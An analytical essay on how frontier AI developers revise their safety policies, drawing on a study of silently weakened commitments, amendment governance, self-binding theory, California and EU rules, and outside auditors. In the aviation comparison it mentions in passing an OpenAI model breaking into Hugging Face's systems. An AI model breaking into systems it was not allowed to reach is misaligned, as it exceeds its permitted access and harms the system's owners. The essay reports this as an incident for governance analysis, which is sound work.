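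Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria. They accept that a company might simplify its public text while improving its internal practice, or might have learned that an old commitment was badly designed. But they conclude that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening unless the company publishes a changelog and explains its changes.

Their comparison lists only edits that lowered a score, so it isn't a balanced record of the two revisions. The scoring also gives less credit for "may" than for "will", even where some discretion is sensible. Zhu traced the same revisions commitment by commitment and found that xAI weakened 17 commitments but strengthened ten and added seven, while Google DeepMind weakened 17, strengthened seven and added eight.

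The complaint about missing explanations fits xAI better than Google DeepMind, which did publish an announcement.

### Five xAI documents and no account

xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 20 February, promised an updated version within three months. The update took six. When xAI (2025) published it on 20 August, some of the changes made the policy broader. The draft covered only future models that weren't yet in development, whereas the new version covers xAI's models "such as Grok". Even the statement that xAI "may utilize" its thresholds was no looser than the draft, which described thresholds that "could be used".

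Other changes are harder to defend. Stelling and colleagues report that in August xAI removed specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI may have thought that the draft didn't apply to Grok 4, or that the thresholds were badly chosen. It could have explained its reason in a short changelog.

In December, xAI (2025) renamed the document its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and stated that it complied with California's new AI law. xAI (2026) replaced it again in June, adding that it expected "significant changes" as its models became more capable. Until then, xAI had required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie, before deploying a model. The June version replaces that limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. The old limit was lenient, since a model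 could lie almost half the time and still pass, but outsiders could check it.

Zhu counted 88 material changes across xAI's four revisions, including one between two drafts ten days apart, and found no changelog, announcement or other statement about any of them. xAI therefore fails the disclosure test, although it was silent about the 23 commitments it strengthened as well as the 43 it weakened.

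### How Zhu measures silence

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve companies' policies and each company's accounts of its revisions. The study follows 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so sentences with "may" count as well as those with "must".

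Zhu classifies each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. A relocated commitment has moved from the policy's binding text to another company document or to a list of recommendations. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu records it as weakened and marks it as mixed.

For each material change, Zhu then asks what someone would learn from the revision account alone. The change is announced if that reader would know that this commitment had changed in this direction. It is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment or its general area, but not what happened to it. It is silent if the account doesn't even identify the area. This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

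strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind made 32 material changes to its frontier safety policy between versions 2.0 and 3.0. It announced eight, partly announced 11 and did not announce the other 13. The strict rate of non-disclosure, which counts partly announced changes as undisclosed, is (13 + 11) ÷ 32, or 0.75. The lenient rate, which counts only the unannounced changes, is 13 ÷ 32, or about 0.41.

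One of the 11 partly announced changes removed the dates and the example of a doubling from the AI research threshold. In the company's announcement, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company had "sharpened" its threshold definitions. That would tell readers where to look, but they would hardly expect a definition to have become less exact. By contrast, the announcement gave the new threshold for harmful manipulation its own heading. The company fully announced three strengthenings and five additions, but none of its 17 weakenings.

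Zhu found 392 material changes across the eight revisions that came with an account of what changed. Of these, 252 (64%) were silent on the strict measure and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. For the 134 changes that were silent only on the strict measure, about a third of the total, the company pointed readers to the right area but didn't explain what it had done there.

These figures leave out xAI because a rate can't be calculated for a company that gives no account of its revisions. If all 88 of its changes counted as silent, the overall rates would rise to 71% and 43%. The published rates therefore slightly understate the share of silent changes across the industry, and a company can keep itself out of them by not explaining its revisions.

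The figures also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text. If a company rewrites a section containing five commitments and describes only one of the changes, Zhu counts four silent changes, though a reader might feel reasonably well warned about the section. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

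### What the accounts left out

OpenAI published a list of twelve changes with its April 2025 revision, but the list does not include a footnote about models derived from an earlier OpenAI model by fine-tuning, distillation (training a model on another's outputs) or quantisation (storing a model's numbers less precisely). Under the footnote, a derived model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the earlier model was below the High threshold, unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly.

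This might be a sensible way to avoid repeating tests, since compressing a model rarely makes it more dangerous. Fine-tuning is different, because developers often do it to improve a model at particular tasks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change without using OpenAI's list. Goldman and Kahn quote him saying OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see the framework updated. thezvi also called the list incomplete and warned readers not to rely on it.

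OpenAI introduced the list with the words "Key changes include", so it didn't claim the list was complete. But some of the omissions matter. For example, none of the twelve items mentions the change to outside testing. In the original framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. Under the revised one, it works with outside testers when it thinks a deployment needs deeper testing and when such testing is available and feasible.

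Anthropic also left out significant changes. The first version of its policy committed it to pausing scaling or delaying deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In version 2.0, it instead promised to act promptly to reduce the risk, and allowed interim measures until the required safeguards were ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account. Version 2.2 still required a pause in training in some circumstances, but Anthropic had softened the general promise well before version 3.0.

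Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping the unilateral pause commitment when it announced version 3.0, but Zhu counted 58 of that revision's 86 material changes as undisclosed by the strict measure and 27 by the lenient one. Anthropic removed, without saying so, its promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards than its ASL-2 standard. It announced a new schedule for Risk Reports, but not that it had dropped the rule requiring full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

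Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, but the announcement doesn't mention the move. Under the old policy, Anthropic expected audits to include attacks by well-known outside experts and checks on a sample of security controls. The compliance document describes regular testing and independent review in more general terms. It has a changelog, but outsiders can't check the changelog against the three earlier versions because Anthropic has withdrawn them.

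Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 as an example of a company explaining why it changed its approach. But a reader can know those reasons without knowing which clauses the company changed.

Companies sometimes edit a policy without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected spelling, but in March 2025 Meta made two material changes to its policy while still labelling it version 1.1. One removed the words "match or" from the description of the models the policy covers, so it now covered only models that exceed the most advanced ones.

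### Marked-up text and long explanations

A marked-up copy avoids most of these problems because it shows every edit. Anthropic links to one beside each of versions 3.1 to 3.4, and Zhu found another for version 2.2. No other company in the study published one.

Zhu gives these five revisions a silent rate of zero by definition, but checked the result by tracing version 3.1 in full. The marked-up text showed all five of that version's material changes. A reader with only Anthropic's changelog and version history would have missed two of them on the strict measure and one on the lenient measure. The two changes concerned how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports and which models it compares an internal model with when deciding whether a report must cover that model.

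The marked-up text is not enough by itself, though. For version 3.1, it showed 15 edited passages, six of them merely editorial, and readers had to find the five material changes among them. Anthropic published nothing explaining whether two of those five changes made the rule stricter or looser. A marked-up text of version 3.0 might have been almost useless, because Anthropic replaced nearly the whole document. For a revision that large, readers need a list of the old commitments and what became of each.

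The length of a company's account is a poor measure of how much of a revision it discloses. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words and had a strict rate of 67%. Google DeepMind described version 3.1 of its framework in 358 words, as a list of six items, and its rate of 48% was the lowest in the study. Across the eight revisions, accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, while the link between length and strict rate was much weaker. Eight cases are too few to be sure of either pattern.

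Lists did somewhat better than prose overall, with strict rates of 61% and 70%. To see whether chance could explain the gap, Zhu tried all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions as prose. The gap was at least as large in 13% of them, so the advantage of lists may be due to chance.

California's law has required large developers to justify material changes since January 2026, but disclosure hasn't visibly improved. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it.

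### Counting what companies added

Zhu's most quoted figure may turn out to be that 75% of changes to existing commitments were weakenings. In all twelve pairs, companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 commitments and strengthened 76. (The figures for individual pairs add up to 77 strengthenings, which makes no practical difference.)

The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up 48% of the changes, with 230 weakenings and 249 strengthenings and additions.

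That comparison isn't entirely fair either, because a new sentence about what a company "may" do counts as much as a deleted promise to stop training. Meta's 2026 rewrite also accounts for 57 of the additions, and without Meta, weakenings are 55% of the total. Zhu could find only an English summary page for Naver's earlier policy, so some of Naver's apparent additions may have been in the original.

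Zhu counts all 54 mixed changes as weakenings. Without them, the share of changes to existing commitments that are weakenings falls from 75% to 70%. If they all counted as strengthenings, the share would still be about 58%.

Companies have mostly loosened their old promises while adding many new ones. Both learning and loosened commitments can explain this pattern, because a company will often remove one commitment and add another whether it is replacing a faulty rule with a better one or a demanding promise with an easier one. The count also doesn't show which commitments mattered most.

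### Whether loosened clauses are harder to find

On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. The table gives the underlying counts, calculated from Zhu's figures, and also covers additions.

| Revision | Weakenings not fully announced | Strengthenings not fully announced | Additions not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 21 of 47 | 6 of 10 | 17 of 22 |
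| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 43 of 56 | 3 of 4 | 12 of 26 |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 19 of 30 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 of 17 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 8 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 6 of 11 | 6 of 13 | 42 of 57 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 10 of 11 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 9 |
| Total | 130 of 187 (70%) | 28 of 54 (52%) | 94 of 151 (62%) |

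If direction made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 70% and 52% would appear about 2% of the time (p = 0.022). That calculation treats every change as independent, but one team usually writes the account of a whole revision, so a vague account will leave many changes unclear at once. Zhu acknowledges that tests of this kind make the result look more certain than it is.

In seven of the eight revisions, companies were less likely to announce weakenings in full than strengthenings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the seven had four or fewer strengthenings, and reclassifying a single strengthening in any of those four would reverse its result. Google DeepMind's two revisions also account for much of the overall gap. Without them, the figures are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings.

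The additions give Zhu's finding some support. In version 3.0, Anthropic fully announced 14 of its 26 additions but only 13 of its 56 weakenings. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Naver also announced additions more readily than weakenings. Meta did the opposite, and so did Anthropic in 2024, when it fully announced more than half of its weakenings but fewer than a quarter of its additions.

On the lenient measure, the gap between weakenings and strengthenings almost disappears. Companies left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings entirely (p = 0.74), but they more often described weakenings vaguely. Microsoft, for instance, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve months. In its changelog, it mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" without explaining that the discussions could now be half as frequent.

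The gap therefore depends on telling announced changes from partly announced ones, the judgement the study's coders found hardest. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of the entries individually. Claude models did all the later checks, and no person coded the changes independently of Zhu. Anthropic makes Claude, and its two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes in the rates. Its strict rates of 56% and 67% are close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. But models from one family may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people.

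Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion. But the models' strict rates on the same sample were 52% and 55%, not far from Zhu's 58%. The finding that companies leave much of a revision unexplained is therefore more reliable than the finding that they are vaguer about what they loosen.

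The lenient rate is less stable than the strict rate. After Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

### Habit or display

Zhu thinks companies describe their revisions in broad themes because of structural secrecy, in which nobody sees how all the small changes add up. But companies are vaguer about changes that weaken their policies than about other changes, and Zhu argues that this fits decoupling better, because a company's account of its revisions is partly for display.

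However, structural secrecy could produce the same pattern. A new safety process usually has a name, a team and a launch date, so somebody will make sure the announcement mentions it, but nobody is responsible for reporting a deleted sentence. An account written from memory could therefore favour new commitments even if its writers didn't care how the company looked.

The companies' most conspicuous weakenings don't fit decoupling very well either. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its unilateral pause commitment. OpenAI's list of twelve changes includes its competitor clause, the removal of persuasion, and an item that begins "Deprioritize safety drills". Meta's changelog records that its response to a high-risk model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A company trying to look careful might be expected to obscure these changes first, though perhaps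 the companies knew that critics would find them anyway.

Google DeepMind's record is the strongest evidence for decoupling. Across two revisions, the company fully announced 11 of 17 strengthenings and none of 23 weakenings. This difference is unlikely to be chance, but a company used to writing short announcements about new features might produce the same record without meaning to hide anything. The published texts aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

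A company's response when someone points out an omission is more informative than the omission itself, because the company can no longer have overlooked the change. Adler complained publicly about OpenAI's treatment of fine-tuned models in April 2025, and thezvi called the list of changes incomplete in May. On 11 June, OpenAI replaced the file with a corrected copy. According to Zhu's comparison, the new copy fixed some punctuation and removed a duplicated passage but didn't add the footnote to the list. Whoever made the corrections may not have known about the complaints. But adding one more line would have taken almost no effort, and it would have made an honest oversight much easier to believe.

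## Who may amend the rules and who can object

Critics told OpenAI publicly that its list of changes was incomplete, but nobody could make the company answer. The test of outsiders' power to object is whether anyone outside a company's management can delay a revision, reject it, or force the company to defend it before it takes effect. A developer that wants to learn has some reason to grant that power, because other people will see faults that its own staff miss, but one that only wants looser rules has good reason to withhold it.

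### Who approves a revision

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the Trust can argue against a change but has no vote. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so critics may get no advance notice.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, approves decisions about models under it, and receives reports of possible breaches. An officer who finds a clause awkward while doing this work can propose changing it. The officer may well know best where the policy fails, but also has the most to gain from making it easier to follow. Staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a board member is among those who receive complaints about the officer's own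 conduct. But employees can't report an amendment as a breach just because they think it is unwise.

OpenAI has published a procedure for amending its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote for regulators. Proposals can come from the Safety Advisory Group, five named senior officials or the executive leadership, and the legal department runs the process. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company "for oversight". OpenAI doesn't say whether an update must wait for either body's review, or whether either body can reject it. The procedure doesn't cover the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level.

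Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the new version. The company doesn't name these bodies or say what happens if they disagree.

None of these procedures lets anyone outside the company delay a revision. Anthropic's comes closest because its board must approve each change, and directors who aren't managers could refuse. Outsiders can't tell whether those directors have ever refused, because the changelog lists only the versions Anthropic adopted.

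### Judging a model and changing the rule

The Trust has more power over Anthropic's Risk Reports than over its policy. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report, and that Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The Trust and the board must both approve any report that relies heavily on marginal risk. In ordinary cases, though, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead, and they tell the board and the Trust afterwards.

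Outside reviewers receive the report with few or no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can say what they like as long as they don't reveal confidential details. They can't stop a model, and they read the report only after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic says it will work towards having outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report.

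These powers apply to a judgement made under the policy, but an amendment can change the standard for that judgement. For example, when Anthropic added a second baseline to its research threshold in version 3.4, some findings that could have met the old threshold were no longer enough. The Trust has to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer, but Anthropic only had to consult the Trust about the definition a reviewer would apply.

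Anthropic must get an outside review of a report if it covers a model that has crossed the same research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic could therefore postpone compulsory review by making the threshold harder to cross, without changing the review clause. In November it announced that the threshold had been met, but it based this on expected future models and judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short. The next Risk Report, due by mid-February, may therefore not require a review unless it covers a more capable model, although the Trust could still ask for one.

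Anthropic could close this gap by giving the Trust a veto over changes to thresholds and to the rules on outside review, while leaving other edits to the board.

### The problem of binding oneself

The philosopher Jon Elster used a story from Homer to study self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, block their own ears with wax, and tie him tighter if he begs for release. The plan works because other people control the rope and can't hear the song. A company that can amend its own scaling policy lacks this safeguard because it can release itself from its commitments.

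The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why people may expect a sincere promise to be broken. Suppose a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes the sensible policy. The builders know this, so they ignore the announcement.

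A promise to pause AI development has the same weakness. A company gives up little by making it while no model is near the threshold, and may gain trust. Once a pause would delay a valuable model, the company does better by amending the promise. Rivals and legislators who foresee this won't rely on the promise, even if everyone who wrote it was sincere.

A promise that nobody can amend has the opposite problem. If the rule proves wrong, the company may ignore it or persuade itself that it doesn't apply. Karnofsky described this kind of pressure under Anthropic's old policy. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more cautious about the comparison with politics, partly because constitutions often bind other people more than the people who wrote them, and because a society has nobody outside it to hold it to its commitments. A company could ask an outsider to do this, such as a regulator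 or an independent trust.

One compromise is to let a company loosen a rule only after a period of public notice. Suppose a rule would delay a launch by 12 weeks, and the company starts the process of changing it on the day it would otherwise have launched:

time saved by the change = delay under the old rule − notice period

If the company can amend the rule overnight, it saves all 12 weeks. If it must give eight weeks' notice, it saves four, and if it must give 12 or more, it saves nothing. It would then have reason to change the rule only if the rule is also wrong for later models. A long notice period therefore discourages changes meant to help one product. A company could still give notice months before a launch, but its critics would then have months to respond.

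An eight-week notice period would have kept the insider footnote that Anthropic changed on 14 May 2025 in force until 9 July. If the footnote applied to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, use equally secure interim measures or delay the launch. But a harmful rule would also last eight weeks longer. Anthropic could allow for that by letting the Trust approve urgent exceptions and by letting stricter rules take effect at once.

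### Rules that regulators planned to revise

Public agencies also have to write rules before they have all the evidence. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 US initiatives for reviewing existing rules, mostly about health, safety and the environment. Only five programmes practised what the paper calls planned adaptation, which means committing in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch and systematically gathering new evidence for the review.

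More than half of the initiatives failed an earlier check, either because the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had carried them out or because they changed nothing of substance. Six of the failed initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies changed rules without studying how the old ones had worked. The US highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to adjust a rule.

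The most developed of the five programmes sets limits for six air pollutants. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science behind each limit every five years. The agency's research staff summarise the evidence, and a committee of outside scientists checks their summary. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the agency only after this check.

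Congress also paid for extra research on airborne particles, and a ten-year programme followed, aimed at the coming reviews. Studies linked the smallest particles most strongly to illness, so the agency stopped regulating total particles and concentrated on those under 10 micrometres across, and later on those under 2.5. It tightened some of the limits on the six pollutants and relaxed others.

The agency missed its five-year deadlines, but opponents could challenge the delays in court. Several reviews started only after they sued and courts ordered the agency to proceed.

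| Feature | US air quality limits | Scaling policies |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Every five years, by law | At least yearly at Google DeepMind; as needed at Anthropic |
| New evidence about the rule | Research planned for the next review | Many tests of models, but few published studies of whether the rules work |
| Separation of evidence from decisions | Outside scientists check the evidence before officials decide | Company staff do both, though outsiders review some of Anthropic's Risk Reports |
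| A way to force a review | Lawsuits | None in the companies' own procedures |

All five programmes kept the people who assessed the evidence apart from those who changed the rules. In aviation, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. FAA staff can join an investigation, but the board excludes them from its discussions of the probable cause. Under a similar arrangement for AI, an outside body would work out which clauses had failed when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI would rewrite its framework only afterwards.

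McCray and colleagues found that outsiders had imposed planned adaptation on the agencies, none of which had been keen to adopt it. Officials had respectable reasons for preferring stable rules. People are less willing to obey a rule that may soon disappear, and an agency that keeps changing its rules may seem to be giving in to pressure. AI developers face the same credibility problem, but they revise their rules readily. Because they also regulate themselves, they have more to gain from a convenient finding than an agency that regulates others, so they have more need to let someone else assess the evidence.

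A US law from 1946 would be easier to copy. It lets affected groups ask a federal agency to amend a rule and requires the agency to explain any refusal. An AI developer could promise to publish an answer to any serious objection. If OpenAI had made that promise, it would have had to explain its footnote on derived models after Adler complained about it.

### What California and the EU require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a "frontier AI framework", comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define this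 term.

Under California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.15, a company that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the Legislature. An earlier draft described by the State Assembly would also have required annual outside audits from 2030.

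The framework that the law enforces may not be the company's scaling policy. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. Anthropic says separate documents will address any legal requirements that exceed or differ from its scaling policy, and it publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the scaling policy may therefore not lead to a fine. The Attorney General could still argue that a scaling policy counts as a framework, because the law defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. But the threat of fines explains cuts to a scaling policy less well if the company has put its legal commitments elsewhere.

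The law's ban on false statements is broader. A developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could apply to an announcement that presents a weaker safeguard as a stronger one, whichever document contains the safeguard. It would probably be harder to use against a company that did not mention the change.

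The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), covers how companies revise their safety frameworks for the most advanced models. According to Zhu's summary, companies that sign the code must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months. They must also send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. According to the law firm Kennedys, a company must assess its framework sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework has become inadequate.

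Signing the Code of Practice is optional, because companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026 by demanding information, gaining access to models or recalling them. A company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before a revision to its safety policy takes effect.

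### How a company can lawfully weaken its policy

Suppose a company covered by both sets of rules promises in its framework to have outsiders test every model before release. On Monday 1 March 2027 its board deletes the promise, and two days later the company releases a model that no outsider has tested. The company must send the new version of the framework to the AI Office by 8 March, and California requires it to publish that version with a justification by 31 March. If it meets both deadlines, it has followed the rules on revisions. The release also complied with the framework in force that day.

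California requires a company to justify a change to its framework but sets no standard for the justification, so the order of events matters more than the reason for the change. If the company had released the model before deleting the promise, it would have broken its own framework and could have been fined.

The public might notice the missing tests anyway, because California requires a report with each new model that describes, among other things, the extent to which outside evaluators took part. But a reader who saw that none had taken part might still have only the old framework to compare the report with, and could mistake a lawful change for a breach.

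The EU rules leave companies less room to weaken their frameworks than California's do. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps the risks from their models acceptable, so the Commission could object that a weakened framework falls short. California lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds and the use of outside assessors, but mostly lets the company decide how demanding to be.

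California included a small amount of planned adaptation in its own law. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to review recent evidence every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered. The department only makes recommendations, so the law separates gathering evidence from changing the rule. It doesn't require companies to do the same with their frameworks.

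### A duty to list every change

Zhu thinks both sets of rules require the wrong thing, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without identifying the clauses it changed. Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment, say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, and let readers check the list against the text.

The eight revisions for which Zhu calculated silent revision rates contained 392 material changes, or 49 each on average. At half an hour per change, a typical list would take about three working days, which is manageable. The list would also help auditors, who would otherwise compare a company's conduct with the current text and not notice that last year's was stricter.

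Companies might disagree with critics about which changes are material. Zhu's definition of a material change covers a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible person, strength, disclosure and consequences. Two AI models closely matched Zhu's judgments about which changes were material, with agreement scores of 0.94 and 1.00, though they disagreed with Zhu about how clearly companies had announced their changes. Independent human reviewers haven't yet tested the definition, so a regulator should test it before relying on it.

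Readers of marked-up text would still have to work out which edits matter, so Zhu is too generous in saying that it would satisfy the duty automatically. Companies should publish both the marked-up text and the list, and justify each loosened clause separately. Google DeepMind would then have had to explain why it removed the years 2020–2024 from its research threshold.

A list would make a weakened commitment much harder to hide, but the company could still adopt it. It might also encourage vaguer policies, because a company that promises only "appropriate" testing can change its practice a great deal without changing the policy's wording. If the list were due 30 days after the revision, critics would be objecting to a rule already in force. Requiring the list before the revision takes effect would give them a chance to influence it.

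### Auditors under the White House accord

Outside auditors may soon be able to check some of this. Reuters reports that six companies agreed, in a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so they may choose their auditors before the standards are set.

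If the auditors only check whether a company follows its current policy, they will miss the effects of amendments. Anthropic's yearly compliance review has a similar limit. Auditors with access to board papers and earlier drafts could, for example, supply the dates missing from the public record of the insider footnote.

xAI's auditor would have an especially useful job, because the company published no account of any of the four revisions Zhu studied. But each company will hire its own auditor, and a company that dislikes the findings could look for another one. The auditors would be more useful if they could publish their conclusions without the company's permission, and if a company had to answer them before its next revision took effect.
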